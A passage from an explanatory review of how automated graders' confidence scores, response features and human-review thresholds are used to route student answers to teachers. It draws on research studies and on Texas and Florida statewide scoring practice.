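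*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

For a cluster with nine correct responses and one incorrect one, the entropy is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.47. With five of each it is 1.0, and with ten of one kind it is 0. A new response gets the entropy of the nearest cluster. Cong and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign that the answer is ambiguous.

They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. Its inputs were the grader's stated confidence, token-probability confidence and agreement share, the cluster entropy, and the response length. Finally, they recalibrated the forest's output and each single score, each with its own fitted S-shaped curve.

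| Score | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Largest gap in any bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.218 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
| Stated confidence | 0.194 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Agreement share | 0.186 | **0.029** | 0.279 |
| Combined, without cluster entropy | 0.172 | 0.066 | 0.155 |
| Combined, with cluster entropy | **0.138** | 0.044 | **0.100** |

Assigning the same confidence of 0.704 to every verdict would give a Brier score of about 0.208, so token probability did worse than a constant. Combining the three model-based scores with length lowered the Brier score by 0.014 relative to the best single score, and adding cluster entropy lowered it by another 0.034.

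The combined score also did well at selective grading. When Cong and colleagues rejected the 40% of responses with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest rose to about 0.900. They didn't report results for cluster entropy or length alone, so the study shows that combining signals can help, but not which kind predicts errors better.

### How much of the gain is regrading?

Some of this improvement may come from regrading the answers rather than from spotting doubtful verdicts. Cong and colleagues trained the forest on human labels to predict whether the student is right, so it grades the answers itself, using the original verdict as an input. They didn't test this explanation, which is an inference from their method and published figures.

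The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Of 1,000 verdicts, 704 are right. If a school accepts 600 and 540 of those are right, only 164 of the 400 rejected verdicts are right, or 41%. With two labels, reversing all 400 would make 59% of them right. A score that only measured doubt shouldn't pick out a group of verdicts with accuracy this far below half, because even a grader that guessed would be right about half the time.

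The forest may be able to use entropy for regrading by telling clusters apart by their exact values, even though entropy doesn't show which label is more common. A cluster of ten responses has an entropy of 0.47 whether it has one correct response or nine. But if the cluster at 0.47 is mostly correct and another at 0.54 has seven incorrect responses and one correct one, the forest can learn to associate 0.47 with "correct" and 0.54 with "incorrect".

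Regrading could lower the Brier score a lot. Suppose the grader calls ten similar responses correct with a confidence of 0.9, but people labeled eight of them incorrect. Their Brier score is 0.65. If the forest learns from similar answers that only 20% are correct, the score falls to 0.16. The correction would be useful to a school, but it comes from knowing how people marked similar answers.

The human labels may matter more than the act of combining. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combined several signals from a panel of judges without using any human labels. The first measures how evenly the panel is split. The second measures how poorly each judge's probabilities match a prediction based on the other judges, and the third how much the verdicts change when the researchers reorder the answers or reword the instructions. They convert each signal to a percentile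 *z* and calculate

risk = 1 − [(1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂)(1 − *z*₃)]^(1/3)

A single high signal raises the risk more than it would raise a plain average. With percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the risk is 0.71, while the average is 0.63.

On five benchmarks, the combined risk predicted errors in the panel's majority verdict with an AUROC of 0.632 to 0.794. It beat the best of four simpler scores on every benchmark, but only by 0.004 to 0.029, and by at most 0.022 on the three larger ones. The tasks and measures differ from those of Cong and colleagues, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

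A simple way to separate regrading from error detection is to use the combined score for the verdicts as well, marking a response correct whenever its probability is above 0.5. If accuracy rose from 0.704 to 0.80 before any responses were rejected, that gain would come from regrading. Any further rise, say to 0.90 after rejecting 40%, would show how well the score detects the remaining errors. For a fair comparison, the original grader's prompt should also include some of the human-labeled answers as examples.

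Cluster entropy also may not measure ambiguity. Cong and colleagues embedded the responses without their questions, so a correct "It evaporated" could share a cluster with the same words given as a wrong answer to a different question. The labels would then be mixed even though each answer is clear. A nine-to-one split within a cluster may also just reflect one student's obvious mistake.

### Why two studies rank the single scores differently

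Vasquez Ferrer et al. and Cong et al. disagree about which single score is best calibrated, though both used SciEntsBank and gpt-oss-20b. The Vasquez Ferrer et al. figures in the table are averages over gpt-oss-20b and two other small graders.

| Score | Calibration error, raw scores (Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues) | Calibration error, recalibrated scores (Cong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.208 | 0.051 |
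| Agreement | 0.227 | 0.029 |
| Token probability | 0.215 | 0.096 |

Recalibration probably explains much of the difference. In the raw scores, every unanimous verdict has a confidence of 1. If 76% of those verdicts are right, lowering their confidence to 0.76 removes a gap of 0.24 between confidence and accuracy. Agreement among five samples takes only a few values, so a fitted curve leaves little calibration error.

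The two studies also differ on which score is worst at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Token probability had the lowest AUROC in Cong and colleagues' study. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study, agreement had the lowest AUROC for the small graders on SciEntsBank (0.561), just below token probability (0.577) and stated confidence (0.588). One reason may be that Cong and colleagues' token probability leaves out the grader's reasoning, so it can favor a different label from the final verdict.

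Stated confidence can also fail to predict errors on other kinds of student work. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), Claude, Gemini and GPT models marked 153 assignments under 27 configurations. Each model gave nearly the same confidence every time, with averages of 60.1, 87.9 and 76.5 out of 100 and standard deviations of no more than 5.4 points. Claude's confidence had no correlation with the size of its errors. For Gemini and GPT, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (correlations of 0.049 and 0.113). The paper leaves these scores out of its analysis, and including them in a combined score would improve it by almost nothing.

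### Length predicts wrong answers better than wrong verdicts

Several studies compare a simple response feature, length, with model-based uncertainty estimates. Most of them measure how well these signals detect made-up content in a model's own answers, rather than errors in grading those answers.

Answer length can be a very effective predictor of errors. In *HalluCXR* (2026), models described chest X-rays, and length alone predicted made-up content with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence, question type and one other variable raised it only to 0.858. Made-up content appeared in 35% of answers in the second-shortest fifth and 97% of those in the longest fifth. This may be partly because longer answers have more room for mistakes. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a mistake, a three-sentence answer has a 27% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-sentence answer has an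 88% chance.

Answer length seems to carry information that uncertainty estimates lack. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's rate of made-up content rose from 0.27 in its shortest answers to 0.85 in its longest, but the uncertainty estimates didn't consistently change with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports correlations of only −0.11 to −0.25 between answer length and confidence based on the first token. Because length and uncertainty overlap so little, they are good candidates for a combined score.

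How well answer length predicts errors compared with other signals depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that length was competitive when answers were scored by word overlap or embeddings, but came last when a language model judged them. Word overlap favors short answers, which helps explain the difference.

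One remedy is to compare right and wrong answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) describes such a test for models that answer from retrieved documents. Once the answers were matched, length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, so it couldn't explain any success an uncertainty estimate still had.

Length is much less useful for predicting a judge's errors. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), the correlation between text length and an outside judge's errors was 0.173, which accounts for about 3% of the variance. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four recent judges on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer on three of the datasets, but there was no such general pattern across the other three. A long answer may be more likely to contain a mistake, but the judge will easily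 catch an obvious one.

### Using the text to choose a judge

Richer features can predict when a particular judge will be wrong. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate predictor for each of ten judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Each predictor used features such as the length, readability, vocabulary and embeddings of the source and response to estimate the chance that its judge's score would be close to a human's. For each new text, the system chose the judges with the highest estimates and averaged their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable judges.

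One task was to judge whether answers were faithful to retrieved documents. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the answers matched the human ranking, measured by Kendall's tau (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship).

| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge | 0.63 |
| All ten judges with fixed weights, learned from human scores | 0.65 |
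| Judges chosen for each text | 0.68 |

The text features add 0.03 over the fixed weights, which are the fairest baseline because both methods learn from human scores. Li, Wang and colleagues didn't include the judges' confidence, so it's unclear whether the features would still help a system that already used it.

In this task, longer answers were harder to judge, but length may not have been the cause. Long answers more often had the middle human score, "moderately ungrounded", while short ones were usually either faithful or clearly not. Half-right answers are hard to judge here, as they are in student work. The predictors transferred only partly to new subject areas, so a school would need marked responses from its own courses to train them.

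A response feature can also indicate when a judge's confidence score is less reliable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. JEV's confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.84 when the two answers it compared had the same style, but 0.76 when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

A program can check whether JEV chose the more elaborate answer, even before anyone knows which answer is wrong. A combined score could then give JEV's choice less weight in those cases. This would be a good test of whether response features add useful information beyond confidence, because elaborateness is plausibly connected to the error and doesn't require human labels for similar answers.

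### Predicting how students will do on exam questions

The evidence for combining text and model uncertainty is clearer in a different task, predicting how many students will answer an exam question correctly. In *Are You Doubtful?*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2025) had nine open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions from a biopsychology course, American medical licensing exams and English reading tests. They measured the average probability each model gave to the correct answer and how often the model chose that answer when the options were shuffled. They then used a random forest to predict the share of students who answered correctly.

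The table shows how much each set of inputs reduced squared error compared with predicting the same average for every question. The percentages come from the best reported result for each set.

| Inputs | Biopsychology | Medicine | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21% | 3% | −1% |
| Model uncertainty only | 23% | 5% | 8% |
| Both | 34% | 15% | 19% |

Combining the two signals worked best on all three exams. For medicine and reading, the combined gain exceeded the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that the effect of a model's uncertainty on the forest's predictions depended on the text. Zotos and colleagues warn that the method needs models that can answer the questions but are still somewhat uncertain, so it may stop working as models improve.

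Xiong and colleagues found a similar benefit on medical exams. Simple features such as question length and the number of options had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.228 on one exam and 0.100 on the other. Adding signals from models that answered the questions raised the correlations to 0.379 and 0.403. But when the researchers also included a model's judgments of which question was harder, made over many pairs, the answering signals added only 0.022 and 0.030, and both confidence intervals included zero.

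These results don't carry over directly to grading. Zotos and colleagues' measures require the right answer, which an exam writer has. A grader's equivalent would be the probability it gave to the right verdict, but a school doesn't know that verdict until a person has marked the response. The method may not depend entirely on knowing the answer, though. On one of Xiong and colleagues' exams, entropy and the margin between the top two options were almost as closely related to difficulty as the probability of the right option, and neither requires the answer.

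## How are hard responses sent to people, and how much work does it save?

A school can use any of these scores to divide the marking between a grader and a person, whether the score comes from the grader, the response or both. Selective grading has four steps:

1. People mark a sample of responses. The grader marks the same sample and produces a score for each verdict.
2. The school finds the lowest threshold at which the verdicts above it stay within its error limit.
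3. The grader marks the remaining responses, and the school accepts every verdict that scores above the threshold.
4. A person marks the rest.

Suppose a grader marks 1,000 responses and gets 200 wrong, and a person needs one minute per response. The table uses invented numbers and counts every mark by a person as correct.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Errors left | Errors as a share of accepted verdicts | Errors as a share of all 1,000 marks | Review time |
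|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 72 | 10.3% | 7.2% | 5 h |
| 0.90 | 500 | 32 | 6.4% | 3.2% | 8 h 20 min |
| 0.95 | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 11 h 40 min |

As the threshold rises, each additional correction takes more of the reviewer's time. At a threshold of 0.80, 300 responses go to a person, who corrects 128 errors, or one every 2.3 minutes. Raising the threshold to 0.90 adds 200 responses and 40 corrections, or one every five minutes. Raising it to 0.95 adds another 200 responses but only 20 corrections, or one every ten minutes.

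The work saved also depends on how the school counts errors. If at most 5% of the accepted verdicts may be wrong, the school needs the 0.95 threshold and can accept 300 verdicts. If the limit applies to all 1,000 marks, including those a person gave, it can use 0.90 and accept 500. The error rate among accepted verdicts is closer to what matters to a student, because at the 0.90 threshold a student whose response only the grader marks has a 6.4% chance of a wrong mark, although the error rate across all marks is 3.2%.

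This grader is also better than the real ones that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested, which could handle at most 19.5% of SciEntsBank responses with a 5% limit on accepted verdicts.

### Setting the threshold

The marked sample has to be fairly large. If 15 verdicts in the sample score above the threshold and all 15 are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 5% takes 59 right verdicts and no wrong ones. If the threshold accepts 30% of responses, people must mark about 200 responses to get those 59. That is a small number for a national exam, but a teacher with a class of 30 would never save any work.

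Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Cost and Quality*, tested the procedure on ten English exam questions and 17 Japanese ones. Their grader was BERT, a much smaller and older language model, which they trained on marked answers to each question. They compared three confidence estimates. One was the probability that the model gave to its chosen score. Another was the trust score:

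trust = *d*_other / (*d*_same + *d*_other)

Here *d*_same is the distance from the response to the nearest training answer with the score the model assigned, and *d*_other is the distance to the nearest one with any other score. If *d*_same is 2 and *d*_other is 6, the trust score is 6/(2 + 6), or 0.75. The third estimate came from a Gaussian process, a kind of regression that predicts both a score and a variance. The variance is usually larger for responses unlike the training answers.

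The trust score and the variance combine the two kinds of signal. They use the model's internal representation of the response but depend on how closely the response resembles answers that people have already marked.

Funayama and colleagues set four limits on the typical size of the scoring error (the root mean square error). The final scores stayed close to the limit in most settings, and the three estimates did about equally well. But the calculation averages the error over all the final scores and treats every human score as perfect. If the automatic grader marks a quarter of the responses with an error of 0.16, the error over all responses is 0.16 × √0.25, or 0.08. A school can therefore always meet the limit by having people mark more of the responses.

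The automatic grader could mark twice as many responses at the strictest limit on questions where two people agreed more often. Funayama and colleagues also found that the thresholds were overcautious on the other questions. If a human mark in the sample is wrong, a confident and correct verdict from the automatic grader looks like an error and pushes the threshold up. The researchers suggest that a person recheck confident "errors" in the sample before the school sets the threshold.

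The sample also reduces the savings. If people mark *L* of *N* responses in advance and the grader handles a share *c* of the others, it saves

*c* × (*N* − *L*) / *N*

of the marking. For the Japanese questions, people had marked 250 answers for training and setting the threshold. With 1,000 responses and a grader that handles half of the rest, the saving would be 37.5%. With 300 responses, it would be about 8%.

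### Can a school reuse a threshold?

A school could avoid much of this work if a threshold that worked for one question also worked for the next. In *Scoring with Confidence?*, Bexte, Horbach and colleagues (2024) tested this on five datasets, including SciEntsBank, Beetle and a German university statistics exam. They used only five marked answers per label for each question and gave each new response the label of the most similar one. The simplest version of their similarity-based confidence score measured similarity by the number of character edits needed to turn one answer into the other, so the score was purely a response feature.

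For each dataset, they chose a target weighted F1 (a weighted average of the labels' F1 scores), usually about 0.1 above what the grader achieved when it marked everything. On SciEntsBank, for instance, the best version scored 0.71 and the target was 0.80. They then found the lowest threshold that reached the target on each question.

The thresholds varied widely from question to question, except with the character-edit version on a set of US citizenship questions, where they ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. For many questions, people had to mark more than half of the answers to reach the target. On average, accuracy barely improved until the threshold was high enough to send people a large share of the answers.

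These results conflict less with those of Funayama and colleagues than they appear to. Bexte and colleagues counted errors only among the responses that the grader marked, so that good human marks wouldn't make up for bad automatic ones. They also had ten marked answers for a question with two labels, compared with 200 training answers for each Japanese question.

The grader did best where students often gave identical answers. Only about a third of the answers to the university exam and the citizenship questions were unique, while almost every SciEntsBank answer is unique. Without any human help, the best version scored 0.91 on the university exam and 0.93 on the citizenship questions.

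### Easy matches first

Large exams have long used repeated answers to save marking work. In 2018, PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, introduced a system that gave each new response the same score as an identical one that people had already marked. The system scored about 25% of text responses, according to *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses ePIRLS* (2024). Later work found that cleaning up the text first could raise that share by about five percentage points with little loss of accuracy.

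*Down the Cascades of Omethi* (Zehner, Shin and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea into a cascade of scoring methods. The first methods match cleaned-up text, which is very accurate but works only for familiar answers. Later ones include fine-tuned language models, which can score new wording but make more mistakes. A response stops at the first method that gives it a score, and a person marks any response that no method scores. On the salt question, "EVAPORATION!!" could stop at the first step because it matches "evaporation", while the cup response would go on to a language model and perhaps a person.

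On 3.8 million PISA responses in 11 languages, the cascade cut manual marking by an average of 71%. Agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, was 0.957 when Zehner and colleagues included the manually marked responses and 0.804 for the automatic scores alone. The lower figure, which applies to responses that no person marked, is still high. The 71% saving is far larger than the studies of single graders suggest. Much of the difference may come from the scale of PISA, where each question has a large stock of marked answers to match.

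The first step of such a cascade is the simplest kind of response-based rule. It uses only the text, and a teacher can see exactly why it accepted a response.

### Learning from the teacher's corrections

The responses that people mark can also improve the grader. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on marked answers and computed a probability for every possible grade. They then rescaled the probabilities:

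*P*(*g*) = exp(*z_g* / *T*) / Σ exp(*z_h* / *T*)

Here *z_g* is the log-probability of grade *g*, and the sum covers every possible grade *h*. The temperature *T* changes how extreme the grader's confidence is, but not which grade ranks first. It is separate from the temperature setting that makes a model's answers vary. If there are two possible grades and their log-probabilities differ by 2, the confidence is 0.88 at a temperature of 1. The best temperature for answers from engineering courses was 1.816, which would lower that confidence to 0.75. For a data-mining course it was 0.337, which would raise the confidence to 0.997. A developer therefore can't assume that a temperature chosen for one course will suit another.

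After each batch, the system trains on the grades of the responses it sent to the teacher, along with similar older examples that keep it from forgetting its earlier training. In a trial of another model without the older examples, agreement with the teacher's grades fell almost to zero. The experiments used existing grades as the corrections, and no teachers took part.

Raikote and colleagues report that the system can mark 35–65% of responses at expert level. They define expert level as a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80. This statistic measures agreement and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. The table shows the main results after at least one round of corrections.

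| Answers | Share accepted | Agreement on accepted responses |
|---|---|---|
| Data mining | 35.1% | 0.882 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.672 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.840 |
| SciEntsBank, after one round | 36.1% | 0.764 |
| SciEntsBank, after two rounds | 43.2% | 0.410 |
| SciEntsBank, after three rounds | 47.5% | 0.715 |

Only two of these results reach 0.80, with 35% and 45% of responses accepted. The 35–65% range is also what Raikote and colleagues aimed for when they chose their thresholds. In the engineering results, raising the threshold improved agreement but halved the number of accepted responses.

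The best result, a weighted kappa of 0.882, was calculated on 46 accepted responses. The published percentages imply that the grader matched the teacher's grade exactly on 21 of them and was within one point on 41, on scales of up to ten points. Weighted kappa can be high when many grades are slightly off, so a school that needs exact grades should check exact agreement separately. The teacher's review was still worthwhile, because the grader had the wrong grade for 69 of the 85 responses it sent for review.

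### Two signals in statewide tests

Some American states already use both kinds of signal. Florida's writing test for grades 4 to 10 uses a scoring engine from Cambium Assessment, which combines a language model with an older model that measures features such as grammar, spelling and sentence quality. According to the Florida Department of Education's *Scoring of B.E.S.T. Writing in 2023–2024 and Beyond* (2023), human scorers receive responses the engine scored with low confidence, unusual responses, and a sample for monitoring the engine. A response can count as unusual if, for example, most of its words don't appear in typical responses.

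Verges's later presentation, *AI-Assisted Responses to Statewide Assessment Writing Prompts*, reports that Florida still used both signals after the spring 2024 test. The Florida Department of Education's *2025–26 B.E.S.T. Writing Fact Sheet* (2025) confirms that the engine scores most responses and adds that school districts can ask for a check of scores they doubt. Ohio also has people review responses with aspects that its engine doesn't recognize, according to the Ohio Department of Education's *Machine Scoring FAQs*.

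Texas has published much more detailed figures. Its reading and writing tests for grades 3 to 10 also use a Cambium engine, which scored 71.8% of 9.69 million responses in spring 2024 without human help. The table, from the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, shows why the rest went to people.

| Reason | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.8% | 9.0% |
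| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Unusual response or score | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| **All** | **27.8%** | **29.2%** |

The random check makes up about a third of the human scoring, but it is the only one of the three that can show how often the engine is confident and wrong. A few days after the test period ended, Texas also retrained the engine on some of the human-scored responses, and the retrained engine then rescored every response.

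A regression calculates confidence by using the engine's outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. For each question, the engine then flags roughly the 10% of responses with the lowest confidence. This threshold limits how many responses people have to score, but it doesn't limit the engine's errors. In random checks, the engine and people agreed on 72.4% of responses to a two-point question in grade 4 and 98.2% of responses to a one-point question in grade 9. Yet the shares sent to people for low confidence were similar, at 17.4% and 15.6%. Both are above 10% because the original and the retrained engine could each flag responses. With a limit on errors instead, people would have received far more of the responses to the first question and hardly any to the second.

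The low-confidence flag finds harder responses. Averaged over the 16 short-answer questions, the engine agreed with people on 87.1% of randomly checked responses and 72.5% of low-confidence ones. By a rough calculation from these averages, sending the flagged sixth of responses to people catches about a third of all disagreements, while a random sample of that size would catch a sixth.

People also found these responses harder, as two human scorers agreed on 84.8% of the randomly checked short answers but only 78.9% of the low-confidence ones. One person's score is therefore not a perfect replacement for the engine's, although the worked example above and the calculations of Funayama and colleagues treat it as one. Of the responses that go to people, Texas has a second person score a quarter of the short answers and all of the essays. An expert settles any disagreement on short answers and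 larger disagreements on essays.

Human review is more useful for some flagged responses than for others. The retrained engine flagged about 65,000 responses for having too many unfamiliar words, and expert scorers gave a 0 to at least 97% of them on every question. The Texas Education Agency is considering whether to stop sending these responses to people. Another flag marks very short essays with surprisingly high scores and essays on which the engine's two models differ by more than one point. Human scores for these essays were spread over much of the scale, so human review was more useful. This flag combines a response feature (length) with a model-based signal (disagreement between the models).

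### What would a response-based rule change?

A school can apply a response-based rule before it grades anything, and without access to the grading model's probabilities. It could send every response unlike the marked examples to a teacher and have a commercial model grade the others. The same responses would go to the teacher if the school later switched models, and the teacher could check why each one was referred.

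The rule would still need a threshold, and Bexte and colleagues' results suggest that one threshold wouldn't suit every question. The rule would also miss many errors, because even entailment, the feature most closely related to grading difficulty in Cong and colleagues' study, explains only 7–9% of that difficulty. Their combined score, which did well at selective grading, also uses the grader's confidence.

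Such a rule can also affect some groups of students more than others. Third graders wrote 11% of the responses in the Texas test but 33% of those with too many unfamiliar words, perhaps because young children misspell more words or type at random. A rule based on overlap with a reference answer could flag answers from students who are still learning English and describe evaporation in simpler words.

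Reviewing one group's responses more often can be fair. Suppose a rule sends 40% of English learners' responses and 20% of other students' responses to a person, and 10% of the verdicts accepted without review are wrong in both groups. If the reviewers make no mistakes, 6% of the learners' responses and 8% of the others' get a wrong mark. The learners may wait longer for their results, but those results are more accurate. If 20% of the learners' accepted verdicts were wrong, 12% of their responses would get a wrong mark despite the extra review. A school therefore needs to know both the review rate and the error rate among accepted verdicts for each group.

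Texas reports how well its scoring engine agrees with human scorers for each group of students, but not how often each group's responses go to a person. On one-point questions, agreement in the random sample ranged from 95.4% to 95.8% across groups, and was 95.6% for students still learning English. This is reassuring about the engine's scores, at least where the human scores are fair.

Response-based rules can also keep a response from reaching a person. In Texas, an essay automatically gets a 0 if it has fewer than nine words, copies at least 80% of its text from the passage or instructions, or is mostly in Spanish. About 10% of essays got a 0 under these rules or because they were blank or refusals such as "I don't know", while 3.7% went to people as unusual. Most of those zeros may be right, but a sensible answer of fewer than nine words would also get a 0 without a person reading it.

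Texas doesn't show human scorers the engine's score, so that score can't influence theirs. A note that a response is "unusual" could similarly influence them by suggesting a problem before they read the response.

In Florida, a flag can lead to an investigation as well as a new score. Scorers who read a flagged essay also look for signs that the student used AI, such as language unusual for the grade level or details the student is unlikely to know. Verges explains that the engine doesn't determine whether AI wrote an essay. If state specialists confirm the suspicion, the district must investigate, and the school can submit other samples of the student's writing as evidence. One student admitted to using ChatGPT. But a student who simply writes unusually well could also be investigated, and this would be more likely if the engine sent unusual essays to people more often.
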